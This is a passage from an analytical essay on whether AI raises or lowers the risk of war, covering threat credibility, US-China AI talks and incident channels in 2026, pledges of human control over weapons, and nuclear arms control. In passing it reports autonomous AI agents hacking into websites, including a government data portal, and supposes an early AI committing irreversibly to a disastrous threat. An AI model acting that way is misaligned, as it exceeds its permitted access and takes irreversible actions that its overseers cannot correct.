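At 20 percent, a fragile B expects to lose 20 by refusing, so it gives up 10. A sturdy B expects to lose only 4 and refuses. The threat is still worthwhile for A, which on average gains 8 from concessions and loses 1.2 from punishments.

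An AI that raised the credibility of A's threats from 5 to 40 percent would therefore lead A to start making threats, with an 8 percent chance of conflict. The danger goes away only when credibility is above 50 percent, because B then always gives in. If A knew which kind of B it faced, it would threaten only a B that would give in, and there would be no conflict at any level of credibility. So the danger comes partly from private information, and it matters whether AI improves commitment or disclosure first.

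### Shortening the dangerous period

Cotton-Barratt proposes several ways to reduce the risk. Researchers could explain the strategic situation to decision-makers before a crisis, and people could stop treating AI as a contest between nations. Governments could work out early how to share the power AI brings as well as the wealth, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake and might not accept money instead.

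Developers could also speed up the AI tools that would do most to prevent war. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the most promising are AI-assisted arms inspections, automated negotiation and tools that help citizens hold leaders to account. In the example with a ten-year dangerous period, getting trusted tools one year sooner lowers the fifty-year risk by about 2 percentage points. But it may be hard to speed up only the helpful tools, because better inspection can also improve targeting.

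Slowing AI down is another possibility. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, but that ways to achieve one are hard to identify. A temporary pause is riskier, because some states might carry on in secret and progress might be more explosive afterwards. If the trusted tools need three years of testing, a three-year pause would provide that time, but if they need more advanced AI, the pause would delay them along with the dangers, without shortening the dangerous period.

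Some precautions don't need a trusted tool. Clifton and colleagues suggest a manual that tells the people who oversee AI systems which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. A government could adopt such a manual without waiting for its rivals, and doing so might prevent an early AI from committing irreversibly to a disastrous threat.

### Fear as a reason to negotiate

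Optimists answer that danger makes states more willing to bargain, and to accept weaker inspections and less reliable enforcers. The tools might therefore be good enough much sooner than in a calm world. Agreements can also start small. Two governments that won't let an AI judge a treaty may still agree on a telephone line, and officials who use the line may find the next agreement easier.

Events in 2026 partly support this, since fear seems to have changed American policy within a few months. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the Biden administration's talks with China about AI. Then Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a powerful new model. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. The Washington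 Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes how the two presidents agreed there to start talks between their governments. In September they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

But it hasn't stopped the race. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days before the two presidents met that month, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The governments are negotiating about accidents while each tries to win a competition that could shift power between them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle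 Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The incident channel is also a small example of a safeguard coming after the danger. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how, after a similar incident between Washington and Beijing, one would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. In November the two sides were still trying to get the channel working, and an investor following the talks wanted to know what would count as an incident and who would staff each end. Safeguards often follow a scare, which is fine as long as the first scare doesn't end in war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

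### Keeping humans in control

Optimists can also point to partial success in pledges to keep people in charge of weapons. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In mid-2026 that was still the only concrete understanding about AI between the two countries, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in *any* military decision AI makes. That is much broader than the Lima pledge, as we would expect if small agreements grow.

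However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement did not appear in any of the written statements after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a general who spends a day weighing the options or an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. Liao thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

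Small agreements can also disappear. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The channel lapsed when the American administration changed, and the two countries had to start again in 2026. They couldn't build trust in a shared AI inspector if the talks restarted every four years.

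All these talks were about AI. Letting a shared AI check or propose the terms would be a much bigger step.

### Arms control without a treaty

Nuclear arms control has gone backwards. Before New START expired in February 2026, President Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and asked for a treaty that included China, but China refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Kremlin said at the time that both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

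On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This is close to a public endorsement of premise 1 by the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had used the same words about nuclear war in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

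The leaders may have been sincere. The alternative to an arms control treaty is usually another year without one, not a nuclear war. Suppose a leader values nuclear war at −1,000 and thinks that going without a treaty raises the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points. Refusing to sign then loses the leader only 1 in expected value, and a leader who values the freedom to build more weapons at 2 will refuse. The huge harm of nuclear war therefore puts much less pressure on states to agree years before a crisis, when a treaty would be safest to negotiate.

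A better negotiator could have added little to Putin's offer, since its terms were simple and both governments knew them. The dispute was mainly about who should accept limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that the United States wants to include China, while Russia wants to include Britain and France. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 warheads each, and China may have about 1,000 by 2030.

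AI might be more useful in designing a treaty among five countries with unequal arsenals. Such a treaty could trade limits on Russia's short-range weapons for limits on American missile defences. Russia and China criticised those defences in May, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). With so many issues to trade, a computer search could find deals that diplomats would miss. But if China expects to have more warheads in 2030, it may do better by waiting, however well designed the treaty is.

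Militaries have made some progress through ordinary talks. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that American and Chinese officers met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Years without a nuclear war would be weak evidence that AI is helping. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI advisers hold the risk in each crisis to 0.5 percent or raise it to 2 percent. The chance that ten crises would all end without nuclear war is 95 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second. After ten such crises, this person should be only about 54 percent confident that the advisers hold the risk to 0.5 percent.

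What governments accept is more informative. The hopeful case would be much stronger if a nuclear state complied with an AI inspector's finding against it, or slowed its own AI development to let a rival inspect the results. A treaty verified by AI would be stronger evidence if it limited something both sides badly wanted and survived a change of leader. A crisis settled with AI mediation would be good evidence if the two sides had been deadlocked and the mediator found the terms, but much weaker evidence if they were about to settle anyway.

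The pessimists' case would be stronger if a navy learned to track its rival's missile submarines before any two nuclear states had accepted a shared inspector, if a state broke off talks because its lead in AI had grown, or if nobody answered the incident line during a real incident. The dangers will have arrived first if a state puts more of its missiles on alert because it fears what a rival's AI could do, before any two rivals have let the same AI examine their military secrets.
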